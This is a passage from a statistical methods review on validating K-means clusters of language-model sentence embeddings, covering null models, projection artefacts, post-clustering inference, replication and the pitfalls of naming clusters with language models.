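3. Draw a null dataset with as many vectors as the real one. Prepare and cluster it in exactly the same way, and compute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Compute the statistic on the real data and count the null draws that look at least as clustered.

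The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of such draws) / (1 + number of all draws)

A small p-value means that the null model rarely produces clustering as strong as that in the real data. With 1,000 draws from the null model, the p-value can't fall below about 0.001.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the researcher scaled the vectors, kept 50 principal components, tried every K from 2 to 30 and reported the best silhouette, each null dataset needs the same scaling, the same reduction and its own best silhouette over the same 29 values of K. Otherwise the real data score higher partly because their result was chosen from more attempts.

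In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) use a cluster analysis of American households' income, savings and occupations to explain how to interpret the test. Their null model kept the dependence between variables but gave income and savings single-peaked distributions. A non-significant result means that the data offer no evidence of real clustering. How to interpret a significant result depends on whether the null model describes the data as well as any model without clusters could. They write that rejecting a "straw man" null model would have been easy and uninformative.

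### What each null model keeps

| Null model | How to make it | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw each coordinate independently from the same normal distribution | The numbers of vectors and dimensions | All other structure |
| Covariance-matched | Draw from one normal distribution with the real mean and covariance | Stretched directions and correlations between coordinates | Separate peaks, curves and skew |
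| Coordinate-permuted | Shuffle each coordinate's values among the vectors, separately from the other coordinates | The distribution of each coordinate | Relations between coordinates |
| Shuffled text | Put the words in random order, then retrain the model or rerun it | Which words occur and how often | Word order and context |
| Untrained model | Run the same text through a model with random weights | Tokens, lengths, positions and architecture | Everything the model learned |

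Beating the isotropic null is weak evidence of groups, since any dataset with one dominant direction would probably do so. The covariance-matched null is a much better starting point because it reproduces the stretched shape that K-means tends to split. But it needs a good estimate of the covariance, and if there are fewer vectors than dimensions, its draws lie in a lower-dimensional space than they should. *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) adjusts the estimate when a set of cluster centroids has fewer than twice as many points as dimensions, and finds that the adjustment introduces its own bias. For gpt-oss-20b, which has 2,880 dimensions, that threshold would be 5,760 sentences, or 40 traces of 144 sentences each, so a smaller study should reduce the dimensions first.

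Permuting each coordinate separately removes the correlations but leaves any peaks within a coordinate intact. If two groups differ mainly in one coordinate, their two peaks remain after the permutation, and the test will miss the groups. The covariance-matched null smooths out those peaks but keeps the correlations. Using both nulls shows which property of the data the clustering depends on.

The last two nulls replace the text or the model, so they can help explain where the clusters come from. Retraining a large language model on shuffled text is too expensive for most researchers, but they can shuffle the words within each reasoning step and run the trained model on the result. If the same clusters appear, they don't depend on word order. If the clusters disappear, the cause could be the lost word order or the model's unusual response to scrambled text.

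An untrained model is an even easier baseline to run. With random weights, sentences that share many tokens still get similar average vectors, so clusters of equations or of sentences beginning with "Wait" could appear without any learning. If the trained model's clusters match those, they are not evidence of a learned function. However, an untrained model probably lacks massive activations, so its vectors may differ from the trained model's in scale as well as in content.

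### When a test rejects a single group

*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes SigClust, a widely used test that defines a single cluster as data from a normal distribution. Its statistic is the cluster index, which is J for two clusters divided by T, so a low value means tight clusters. The test fits a normal distribution to the data and simulates the index under it. Rotating the data doesn't change the index, so the test needs only the variance along each principal direction. For gpt-oss-20b that is 2,880 numbers, compared with about 4.1 million for a full covariance matrix.

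Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, give the value that the index approaches for a large sample from one normal distribution:

1 − (2/π) × (share of the variance along the strongest direction)

For Liu and Shu's DeBERTa vectors, this gives about 0.80, so only an index well below that would count against a normal distribution.

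A significant result would not prove that there are two groups. Points spread evenly along a line have an index of 0.25, lower than the 0.36 of a normal distribution, so with enough data the test rejects a single normal distribution even though the points have no gap between them. Kimes and colleagues describe a related problem with repeated splitting. Half of a normal distribution isn't normal, so once K-means has cut a single group, a test on either half can be significant but uninteresting. Their procedure therefore tests a split only if the split above it was significant, and uses a stricter threshold for smaller branches.

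Helgeson and Bair replace the normal distribution with a single-peaked one. For each coordinate, they smooth the observed distribution just enough to leave one peak, draw new values from it, and then restore the correlations between coordinates. This null can match flat or skewed data, so rejecting it is stronger evidence of groups. But it can't match every continuous shape. For points spread evenly along a half circle, two centroids leave 32% of the variance unexplained, while even a completely flat null with the same covariance leaves 37%. With enough points, the test would reject the null although the half circle has no gap. If hidden states follow a curve as a model works through a problem, the test could also reject the null for reasoning steps that don't form separate groups.

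A test for separate peaks can also miss real groups. Two equally large normal groups with the same spread form a single peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, even if the model treats the two kinds of sentence differently.

### A test case from word embeddings

Quigley applied several of these nulls to GloVe and Word2Vec, two well-known sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. These vectors are static, meaning each word has the same vector in every context. The method carries over to reasoning traces, but the results don't, because the study didn't use pooled sequences or a language model's hidden states.

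The main tests used samples of 2,000 words, with vectors scaled to unit length, and ten draws from each null. The table compares four measurements with their averages under the covariance-matched null.

| Measurement | GloVe | Null | Word2Vec | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension: how many directions a word's neighbours seem to spread in | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
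| Departure from a tree shape | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| Most neighbour links to any one word | 257 | 195 | 113 | 83 |

The first two signals differed clearly from the null, each lying at least 45 null standard deviations from the null mean. The other two were within three. Points drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance depart from a tree shape by nearly the same amount as the words do, so the words' low departure is not by itself evidence that they form a hierarchy.

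To test whether the surviving signals come from which words occur together, Quigley trained new vectors on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies. With skip-gram, the local dimension was 33.8 below the null for the intact text but only 4.6 below it for the shuffled text. With GloVe, the shuffled versions were slightly above their null. The low local dimension therefore depends mostly on context.

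The overlap signal was less clear, because shuffled skip-gram vectors reproduced 91% of the excess. However, they did so with a few hubs, words that were neighbours of very many others, with up to about 900 links compared with 74 in the intact version. Two very different arrangements can give the same score, so a second statistic is needed to distinguish them. A silhouette has the same weakness, since one remote clump and a dozen moderate groups could give the same average.

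Quigley also looked for tight clusters among 20,000 words with HDBSCAN, which left about 95% of them unassigned. GloVe had three clusters, one of very common words and two of decimal numbers. Word2Vec had seven, including standard news-agency phrases, first names, surnames, cities from the datelines of articles, and basketball and ice hockey players with their teams. Most of these clusters seem to reflect recurring formats in the training text, such as lists of players in match reports. Colours, animals, emotions and body parts formed no clusters of their own. In the vectors trained on Wikipedia, two of the eight clusters looked like topics, and one of those was biochemical vocabulary. The shuffled versions that Quigley checked had no clusters.

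Removing the tight clusters left 73% of the excess overlap in GloVe and 91% in Word2Vec, so most of the structure beyond covariance was spread through the whole cloud of vectors. K-means clusters of GloVe words, with K from 50 to 200, had about as much overlap as random sets of words of the same size. Vectors can therefore be far from normally distributed without falling into K groups, and a study of reasoning steps needs to test directly for groups.

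The number of draws and samples also matters. Results from two samples of the same GloVe vectors differed by three standard deviations of the null, so Quigley treats results below about seven standard deviations as provisional. A study of sequence vectors should repeat the test on several samples, ideally from different problems.

### Pictures made by t-SNE and UMAP

Many papers support their clusters with a two-dimensional map made by t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods try to keep each point's neighbours nearby. t-SNE first turns the distances dᵢⱼ between points into neighbour weights,

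pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers all points other than i, and σᵢ sets how far point i's neighbourhood reaches. It then arranges points on the page so that similar weights result.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the weights this formula gives. The addition multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the map doesn't change either. Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 10 apart between them, so the silhouette is 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes these distances 100.005 and 100.5, and the silhouette drops to 0.005, but t-SNE can draw the same map for both datasets. Bergam and colleagues also proved that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close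 to 0.

The same thing could easily happen with real sequence vectors. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE could make weak groups look well separated. Adding a constant keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so the map may be right about which points are closest and wrong only about the gaps. Earlier proofs also show that t-SNE displays well-separated groups faithfully, but a reader can't tell from the map alone whether the groups are well separated in the original data. The map may also hide outliers, because t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others.

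UMAP can make clusters look much more separated than they are in the original features. In an audit of khipus, the knotted cords that the Inka used for records, Contreras (2026, *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*) described 619 khipus by 27 features, projected them to two dimensions with UMAP and found three clusters with HDBSCAN. Their silhouette was 0.817 in the projection but 0.062 in the original features. When Contreras permuted each feature separately and repeated the whole procedure, about 16% of the permuted datasets had a silhouette at least as high in the projection. UMAP and HDBSCAN can thus produce clusters with a high silhouette in the projection even when the features are unrelated to one another.

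In the original features, the silhouette beat the covariance-matched null (p = 0.036) but not the permuted one (p = 0.949), whose average was 0.259, four times the real value. Contreras attributes this to the distributions of the individual features, which contain many zeros because missing entries were counted as zero. The clusters mostly followed how completely someone had recorded the cords' twist direction. A researcher who used only the covariance-matched null might have reported them as three styles of khipu.

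Researchers should compute the silhouette and run the null test in the space where K-means ran. If that space is a UMAP projection, they should apply UMAP to every null dataset too, and also report the silhouette computed on the original vectors.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

An ordinary t-test is misleading for checking whether two K-means clusters differ, because K-means forms clusters by making them different. The t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and with large samples a value above 2 usually counts as significant.

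Suppose K-means splits 1,000 points from one normal distribution with variance 1 into two halves of 500. The halves again average about −0.80 and 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.60 each. The t-statistic is

1.60 / (0.60 × √(2/500)) ≈ 42

although there is only one group. The same error occurs if a researcher clusters sentence vectors and then tests which coordinates "distinguish" the clusters.

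Holding out half of the data doesn't help, because the researcher still has to use the held-out points' positions to assign them to clusters (Chen and Witten, *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, 2022). In the example, K-means on 500 points would place the cut near zero. Sorting the other 500 by that cut and comparing the two sides gives a t-statistic of about 30. Sentences from one trace also aren't independent, and splitting dependent observations gives dependent halves (*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics*, 2023). Researchers should therefore at least keep all the traces for a problem on the same side of a split.

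Chen and Witten's remedy is selective inference, which accounts for the use of K-means to select the comparison. Their p-value is the probability that two centroids would be at least as far apart as observed if the true means were equal, considering only datasets for which K-means would make the same assignments in every round. To compute it, they consider moving the two clusters closer together or farther apart and find the distances at which those assignments stay the same.

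In the example, the point nearest the cut is typically about 0.00125 away from it. The two halves are 1.596 apart, and if they moved closer together by more than 0.0025, that point would change sides. We should therefore compare 1.596 only with distances above 1.5935. If we ignore the earlier rounds of K-means, about 37% of those distances would be at least 1.596 by chance, so the apparent difference is no longer significant.

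*Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to several clusters, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to individual coordinates. Chen and Witten's version assumes independent observations with normal noise of the same known variance in every coordinate. Sequence vectors break these assumptions because their coordinates are correlated and have very different variances. The test also compares the clusters' average positions and does not check for a gap between them. If the true positions of sentences were spread evenly along a line, the averages of the two halves would differ, and the test could correctly detect this difference even though there were not two groups.

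Another remedy splits every vector instead of the set of vectors. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, call this data thinning. For a normally distributed number x with noise variance σ², the even version draws a random number e with mean 0 and variance σ²/4, and forms

x₁ = x/2 + e and x₂ = x/2 − e

The two parts are independent. The researcher can find the clusters with the first parts and test for differences in the second.

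This works only if the researcher knows σ². If the assumed variance is v, the two parts have covariance (σ² − v)/4. In the example with 1,000 points, assuming a variance of 0.5 instead of 1 would give the parts a correlation of 1/3 and produce a t-statistic of about 9, even though the data contain only one group. With real clusters, the right σ² is the variance within them, which the researcher can't measure without first knowing the clusters. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) describes this as a circular dependency.

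Given these assumptions, simulation is often more practical for sequence vectors. The researcher can cluster each simulated null dataset and compute the same t-statistic on it. Samples of 1,000 points from one normal distribution would repeatedly give values near 42, so a value of 42 from the real data would be unremarkable, while 80 would count against that null.

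## Whether the same clusters return in new runs, samples and models

If a group is a real feature of the model's representations, K-means should find it again from other starting centroids, in other sampled sentences and on another set of problems. Levine and Domany's *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* proposes a test of this kind, which clusters random parts of the data and measures how well the results agree. The test works with any clustering algorithm and needs no definition of a cluster, but a failure can have several causes, depending on what the researcher changed.

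| What changes | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| Random start | The search stopped too early, or very different divisions fit almost equally well |
| Sample of sequences | There are too few sequences, or the boundaries run through dense regions |
| K | The boundaries depend on how many centroids the researcher allowed |
| Layer | The model makes the distinction only at some depths |
| Dataset | The clusters reflect the topics or format of the first dataset |
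| Model | The other model organises the same text differently |

Many papers report that a conclusion holds when K changes, which is weaker evidence than the same clusters returning. For example, Minegishi and colleagues still found cycles when they changed K, but that doesn't tell us whether any particular cluster survived.

### Measuring agreement

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 7 in the next. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by looking at pairs of sequences. Let P and Q be the numbers of pairs that the first and second clusterings put together, S the number that both put together, and T the number of all pairs. If the sequences fell at random into clusters of the same sizes, the expected value of S would be E = PQ / T. The index is

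ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

Suppose two runs divide eight sentences as follows.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | A | A | A | B | B | B | C | C |
| Second run | Z | Z | X | X | X | X | Y | Y |

The first run puts 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 pairs together, and the second puts 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 together. Five pairs are together in both runs. There are 28 pairs in all, so E = 7 × 8 / 28 = 2, and the index is (5 − 2) / (7.5 − 2) ≈ 0.55.

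The two runs agree on 23 of 28 pairs, or 82%, if we count pairs that both put in different clusters and don't correct for chance. This uncorrected measure is misleading when K is large. Two random divisions into 50 equal clusters would agree on about 96% of pairs, because nearly every pair is in different clusters in both.

The researcher can also match the clusters one to one. Matching A with Z, B with X and C with Y leaves only sentence 3 out of place, so the two runs differ on one sentence in eight. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) calls the smallest such share, over all possible matchings, the minimal matching distance. If both runs used the same vector space, the researcher can instead match the centroids by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. All the centroids should be matched at once, because if each new centroid were matched to the nearest old one, two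 could be matched to the same old centroid and a missing cluster would go unnoticed. A one-to-one matching also pairs every cluster even when there is no good match, so the researcher should check that matched centroids are much closer to each other than to the rest.

A single score for the whole clustering can hide one robust cluster among many unstable ones. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (Masoero, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes Hennig's remedy, which is to score each cluster separately. For each cluster in the original result, the researcher finds the cluster in the new result with the greatest overlap, which is the number of members they share divided by the number in either. In the example, A scores 2/3, B scores 3/4 and C scores 1. The researcher repeats this over many random subsamples, counting only the sequences present in both results, and averages the scores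 for each cluster.

### When different starts disagree

If two starts give different clusters, the researcher should first compare their values of J, the total squared distance that K-means is designed to minimize. If J is much higher for one start, the search failed there, and more starts may solve the problem.

If the values are nearly equal, the disagreement is more informative. Li and Cao (2026) prove in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering* that when groups are compact and far apart, every division with a nearly minimal J must be close to the true one. Let D be the largest distance from any point to the centre of its own group. The proof requires all the centres to be more than 2D apart, and the guarantee gets stronger as the separation increases beyond 2D. Two very different divisions with nearly minimal J are therefore evidence against K groups separated by that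 much.

They are not evidence against every kind of group, because the condition is hard to meet in many dimensions. The two groups in 100 dimensions from the earlier example are easy to separate with centres only 4 apart. But a typical point lies about 10 from its centre, so the centres would have to be more than 20 apart to meet the condition. Lederman and colleagues showed that Lloyd's algorithm can also stay close to its starting point in such data. Different starts will then give different clusters even though the groups are real.

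Li and Cao also show that errors are concentrated near the boundaries between clusters, while points deep inside a cluster can be assigned correctly even if the overall solution is imperfect. A researcher could therefore report the sentences that stay together in nearly every run and leave the others unassigned.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) compared five clustering runs on GPT-2's vocabulary, which consists of single tokens rather than pooled sequences. The adjusted Rand index fell as K rose but stayed far above zero, the value expected from random assignment. Beating zero is a weak test, though, because data with any consistent shape should do so.

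### Why clusters can be stable without being groups

K-means can produce similar clusters in new samples even when the data contain only one group, and the result looks more reliable as the samples grow. For example, draw two samples of 1,000 points from the same one-dimensional normal distribution and run K-means with K = 2 on each. Both cuts fall near the middle, typically about 0.06 standard deviations apart. When both cuts are applied to the same points, only about 2% of the points change sides, and the adjusted Rand index is about 0.91. With 10,000 points in each sample, the index is about 0.97.

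The same happens with an elongated cloud in many dimensions, because K-means cuts across its longest direction every time. If sentence vectors vary most with length or position, that alone will make the clusters return in every sample. In a plane, the best cut through a perfectly round cloud could run at any angle, so two large samples would have an average index of only about 0.33. Neither cloud contains groups, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.33 comes entirely from their shapes.

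von Luxburg's overview gives the general result, which Ben-David and others proved in 2006 and 2007. It concerns an ideal K-means that always finds the lowest J. If a single set of centroids is best for the whole population, the clusters become perfectly stable as the sample grows, whatever K is. They stay unstable only if several sets tie, which usually requires a symmetry. von Luxburg calls this interpretation "distressing", since real data are rarely symmetric and nearly every K would pass.

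Real groups can also fail the test when K is wrong. Suppose three equal groups are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and K = 2. K-means has to merge two of them, and the three possible mergers are equally good, so two samples lead to the same merger only a third of the time. If one pair is slightly closer together, K-means merges that pair every time, and the clusters are stable even though K is still wrong.

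### What defenders of stability reply

One reply is that the speed at which instability disappears still matters. Shamir and Tishby showed that instability multiplied by the square root of the sample size approaches a fixed value that depends on K. This value tends to be large if the boundaries run through dense regions, because many points change sides when a boundary moves slightly. It is about 0.75 for a normal distribution cut in half, but only about 0.005 for two equal normal groups with centres six standard deviations apart. With 1,000 points, about 2.4% would change sides in the first case and 0.02% in the second. The researcher should therefore compare the instability with that of a null model of the same size instead of asking whether it is low.

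This reply is incomplete. High instability does indicate that boundaries run through dense regions, but such boundaries can also be stable if the centroids vary only parallel to them. Von Luxburg considers examples of this artificial and expects boundaries in dense regions to be unstable for most real data. The elongated cloud is a reason for caution, because its boundary runs through the densest region and the adjusted Rand index is still above 0.9.

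In a second reply, *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) dropped the assumption of an ideal algorithm and studied the ordinary one on two well-separated normal groups on a line. If each group contains at least one starting centroid, the centroids stay in the groups where they began. With K = 2, every such start gives the same result. With K = 3, one group has two centroids and is cut in half, and the start determines which group. Disagreement between starts can therefore show that K is too large. The proof covers only this simple case, with unlimited data and the centres at least 14.5 standard deviations apart in the worked example for K = 3. It gives no conclusion when K is too small.

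Keeping only the best of many starts, as is usual, can hide this signal. If one group is larger or more spread out, splitting it always gives the lowest J, so the best result is the same every time. Researchers who want to use stability to choose K should compare the individual starts as well as the best result from each set.

von Luxburg's conclusion is "cautiously optimistic", but only for a few well-separated, roughly round groups. The arguments apply to about 10 clusters and not to about 100, so they offer little support for a choice such as the 200 clusters of Minegishi and colleagues. Instability also rises with K in data without any groups, so the K with the lowest raw instability is a poor guide.

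### Groups that come from a single source

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They ran three conversations for each of five models and cut each one into 100 intervals of ten rounds. An OpenAI text-embedding model, rather than the models in the conversation, turned each interval into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For long intervals, the researchers embedded the text in chunks and averaged the chunk vectors.

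For each model, they ran spherical K-means on the 300 vectors, with K from 2 to 10 and 30 random starts for each K. They chose K mainly by silhouette score, excluded solutions with very small clusters, and used the adjusted Rand index to check whether the clusters were stable across starts. They then compared the clusters with two sets of labels using adjusted mutual information, a relative of normalised mutual information that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

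| Labels | Agreement with the clusters, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Which conversation the interval came from | 0.202 to 1.000 |
| Broad phase of the conversation | −0.006 to 0.138 |

A score of 1.000 means that, for at least one model, each conversation formed its own cluster. The clusters usually persisted over long stretches of a conversation, but they followed no common order from early to late. A reader who saw only one conversation move between clusters could easily have called them "opening" and "development", but those labels would not have fit the other two conversations.

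Some clusters did recur. Both of Phi-4's clusters appeared in all three conversations, one with words about clarifying a task and the other with words about feedback and learning. The clusters were fairly close together, with an average cosine distance of 0.162 between centroids. Speakers' names might explain part of the separation between conversations, since each conversation had its own names and the speakers could use them.

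A cluster of reasoning steps can likewise come from a single problem, and the usual test, which resamples sentences, won't detect this. Suppose a cluster consists of 144 sentences from one problem's trace. A random half of all the sentences will include about 72 of them, so the cluster will come back every time. If the researcher instead samples half of the problems and keeps all their sentences, the cluster can come back only half the time.

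Counting the sources in a cluster can also mislead, because one source might supply most of the sentences. For example, a cluster of 100 sentences from 20 problems might have 81 from one problem and one from each of the others. If pᵢ is the share of sentences from problem i, the effective number of sources is 1 / Σpᵢ², which is 20 for equal shares but only about 1.5 here. A recurring function should have many effective sources, unless few problems need it.

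### Replication on a second dataset

A stronger test uses a second dataset, such as competition problems if the first contained school problems. Masoero and colleagues describe the procedure for studies of cancer subtypes, and it applies directly to sequence vectors.

1. Run K-means on the first dataset and keep the centroids.
2. Assign each sequence in the second dataset to the nearest of those centroids.
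3. Run K-means afresh on the second dataset.
4. Compare the two sets of labels for the second dataset with the adjusted Rand index.
5. Repeat with random draws from both datasets to see how much the index varies.

The second dataset must be prepared in exactly the same way as the first, using the first dataset's mean, scaling and principal components. The result can also depend on which dataset comes first, so it's worth swapping them and repeating the test.

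In one simulation by Masoero and colleagues, two datasets each have three equally large groups of points in a plane. Groups A and B occur in both datasets, C only in the first and D only in the second. D lies nearer to B than to A, so the centroids from the first dataset put B and D in one cluster, while a new clustering of the second dataset separates them. With large samples and no other errors, the adjusted Rand index between these two sets of labels would be about 0.57. That average doesn't show that A replicates well, B partly and C not at all. Masoero and colleagues therefore also calculate a local score for each point, which compares the other points in its cluster under each set of labels. The score was relatively high for a point in A and essentially zero for a point in C.

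A low index may also result from a shift of the whole dataset. If the second dataset's vectors are all shifted in one direction, perhaps because its sentences are longer, many will be nearest to the wrong centroids even if the same groups exist. Centring each dataset separately and repeating the test would reveal this. Two elongated clouds with the same orientation would also give a high index, even without distinct groups, so null versions of both datasets should go through the same five steps.

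Clustering two datasets together doesn't test replication, because both datasets help to place the centroids. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) ran K-means with K = 50 on the hidden states of single tokens from layer 17 of Phi-4. They fitted separate clusters to each of four kinds of task, and a joint set to two of them, route planning and competition mathematics. The joint set makes it easy to compare how often each cluster appears in each task, but it can't show that the same clusters would return if each task were clustered separately. They also repeated a comparison between Phi-4 and its reasoning version with K = 100. Tokens from the reasoning version again fell more often in a cluster for choosing the shortest next step, and tokens from Phi-4 in one for trying every route. This replicates the interpretation of the clusters, which is useful, but not their membership.

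### Other layers and other models

Centroids from two models can't be compared directly. The vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if they don't, the 50th dimension in one model has no particular relation to the 50th in another. Two layers of one model are easier to relate because each layer adds to the output of the one before. For the same reason, agreement between neighbouring layers is weak evidence of replication.

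Clusters from two models can be compared by giving both models the same text, clustering the sequences separately in each and comparing the labels. Mean-pooling makes this easier because each model produces one vector per sentence, even if the two split the sentence into different tokens. With reasoning traces, at least one model must process text it didn't generate, which may change its hidden states. Wording could explain the agreement between models if clusters based on word counts match each model's clusters as well as the models' clusters match each other.

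Broad divisions seem to carry over between models better than fine ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), each cluster contained prompts from only one of four tasks, in all three models. Within tasks, the clusters differed between models. For example, Llama's separated three variants of arithmetic, while GPT-2's separated variants of a task about identifying a person in a sentence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small models trained from different random seeds also shared large-scale structure but differed in detail. It used UMAP maps of single-token measurements rather than K-means, so the similarity is partly a visual judgement.

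In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) compared seven models on the same 36,308 Reddit comments. They asked each model to identify the emotion in a comment and ran K-means on the hidden state at the final position of the prompt, without mean-pooling. The silhouette was highest at K = 2 in every model, and the two clusters separated positive from negative comments with 78% to 84% accuracy. This is a strong replication across models, but a continuous range from negative to positive would give the same result, and the prompt asked every model about emotion.

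With K = 28, comments with different emotion labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as comments from different families. The pattern held across nearby layers, other values of K and other starting points. It was weaker and less consistent with agglomerative clustering, although that test also changed the distance measure. In the smallest model, adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the 28 labels fell from 0.171 to 0.045 when the researchers replaced the original vector with an average over the comment's tokens. The agreement between models may therefore not extend to mean-pooled vectors.

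## Naming clusters and comparing them with known functions

To name a cluster, a researcher usually reads the sequences nearest its centroid and looks for a role they share, such as "restating the problem". When there are many clusters, researchers often use a language model for this. *KletterMix* (2026), which assembles German text for training language models, used a large Qwen3.5 model to write a topic label, a short summary and keywords for each cluster from example documents. It treats the labels as descriptions that need not fit every document. A study that counts how often a model "checks" its work needs labels that fit more reliably, because the count includes every sentence in the cluster.

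### What central examples hide

The sequences nearest a centroid are often the most uniform part of the cluster. Minotto, Claessens and Otto (2025), in *Exploring homology detection via k-means clustering of proteins*, ran K-means on protein vectors and predicted that proteins from different species in the same cluster are close evolutionary relatives. They then checked the predictions against a database of proteins known to belong together. For seven species of parasite, the prediction was right for 63.7% of all such pairs, but for 90.5% of the pairs nearest the centroids. Looking only at the central pairs would have made the clusters seem much more uniform than they were.

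The sentences nearest a cluster's center are likely to be long, because mean-pooled embeddings are less noisy when they average over more tokens. A name based on the ten nearest sentences could therefore describe the cluster's long sentences well and its short ones badly.

A plot can leave out a cluster's outer members. Grigson, McKerral and colleagues (2022), in *Organizing the bacterial annotation space with amino acid sequence embeddings*, used K-means to sort 25,000 bacterial proteins of unknown function into 12 clusters. Their map shows only the 100 proteins nearest each centroid, about 5% in total, so a reader can't tell whether the clusters overlap. The researchers inferred that proteins in the same cluster probably have similar roles, but had not yet tested this in the laboratory.

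The remedy is to read random cluster members as well. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) checked its names on 30 random members of each of 12 clusters. The name fitted at least 75% of the sampled members in 11 clusters, and more than 90% in seven. These clusters contained single tokens in context, not pooled sequences. Thirty members give only a rough estimate. If 27 fit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

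### Names for sets that have nothing in common

A plausible name for a cluster is weak evidence that it is a real functional group, because a language model can also find a plausible name for a random set. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 4,146 sets of genes, each with a known shared function. They had GPT-4o propose up to five functions for each set and rate its confidence in each one from 0 to 1. Then they replaced some or all of the genes with random ones. Average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the intact sets to 0.69 for the completely random ones.

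A statistical test separated the sets much better. It compared the text embedding of a proposed function with embeddings of gene descriptions, and counted the proposal as supported if it was clearly closer to the genes in the set than to other genes. By this test, 83.2% of the proposals for intact sets were supported, compared with 43.2% when half the genes were random and 6.4% when all were random.

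The model's instructions may also matter. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2024), Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues told five models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if they had no confidence in a shared function. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of random sets, but Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were falsely confident. The two experiments differed in both models and prompts, so they don't show why GPT-4 declined far more often than GPT-4o lost confidence. Newer models may do better than any of these, but a researcher should still always allow the model to decline and include some random sets to see whether it does.

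Human judgments of clusters also need to be compared with judgments of random groups. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), annotators examined 279 clusters of single-word vectors, made by hierarchical clustering. They found 87.1% of the clusters meaningful, with substantial agreement among themselves. But a cluster could qualify because its words shared a subject, ending, capitalization or position in the sentence, and allowing more kinds of pattern makes it easier to find one. Without a figure for random groups of words, it is hard to know how impressive 87.1% is.

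Vectors drawn from a normal distribution have no sentences attached, so nobody can name clusters of them directly. The easiest substitute is a random set of real sentences, as large as the cluster. A stricter substitute is the set of real sentences nearest each centroid when K-means is run on the artificial vectors. Those sentences would resemble one another because they come from one region of the space, even if no gap surrounds it. If the names given to these sets pass the same tests as the real clusters' names, the real clusters' names are not evidence of separate groups.

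Another baseline is a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used this baseline with sparse autoencoders on single tokens instead of K-means on sequences. Llama 3.1 70B explained each direction the autoencoders learned from examples, then judged whether highlighted tokens in other examples fitted the explanation. In Pythia-6.9b, the largest model tested, the explanations scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The random models' directions tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. An accurate explanation therefore may not describe anything the model learned in training.

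### Whether a name picks out its own cluster

Suppose the name "calculating" fits 27 of 30 random members of a cluster. If it also fits 24 of 30 sentences from other clusters, it does little to distinguish this cluster from the others. For example, "calculating" would fit both the "Multiplicative" and "Additive" clusters of Minegishi and colleagues.

Language models often choose such broad names. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of GPT-4's names for real gene sets closely matched the official ones. In roughly a third of the other cases, the name matched a more general category. For example, GPT-4 proposed "Lipid Metabolism and Trafficking" for a set officially called "Negative Regulation of Triglyceride Catabolic Process". The broader name is defensible but would fit many other sets.

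Blind assignment tests whether the names describe their clusters. The researcher gives a judge the list of names and a shuffled set of held-out sentences, ideally from new problems, without revealing their clusters. The judge assigns each sentence to a name, and the researcher counts how many assignments match the K-means clusters. If one cluster holds 40% of the sentences, always choosing its name would score 40%, so the results for each cluster matter more than the total. If the judge often confuses two names, the names may be too broad, or K-means may have split one group in two.

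*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) used a simpler quiz. Annotators saw a cluster's prominent journals and papers and chose among four names, three of which came from random other clusters. Two annotators made the same choice for 38 of 50 botany clusters, which measures their agreement rather than their accuracy. They also saw the same papers the language model had used to write the names. A harder quiz would show different papers and take the wrong names from neighbouring clusters.

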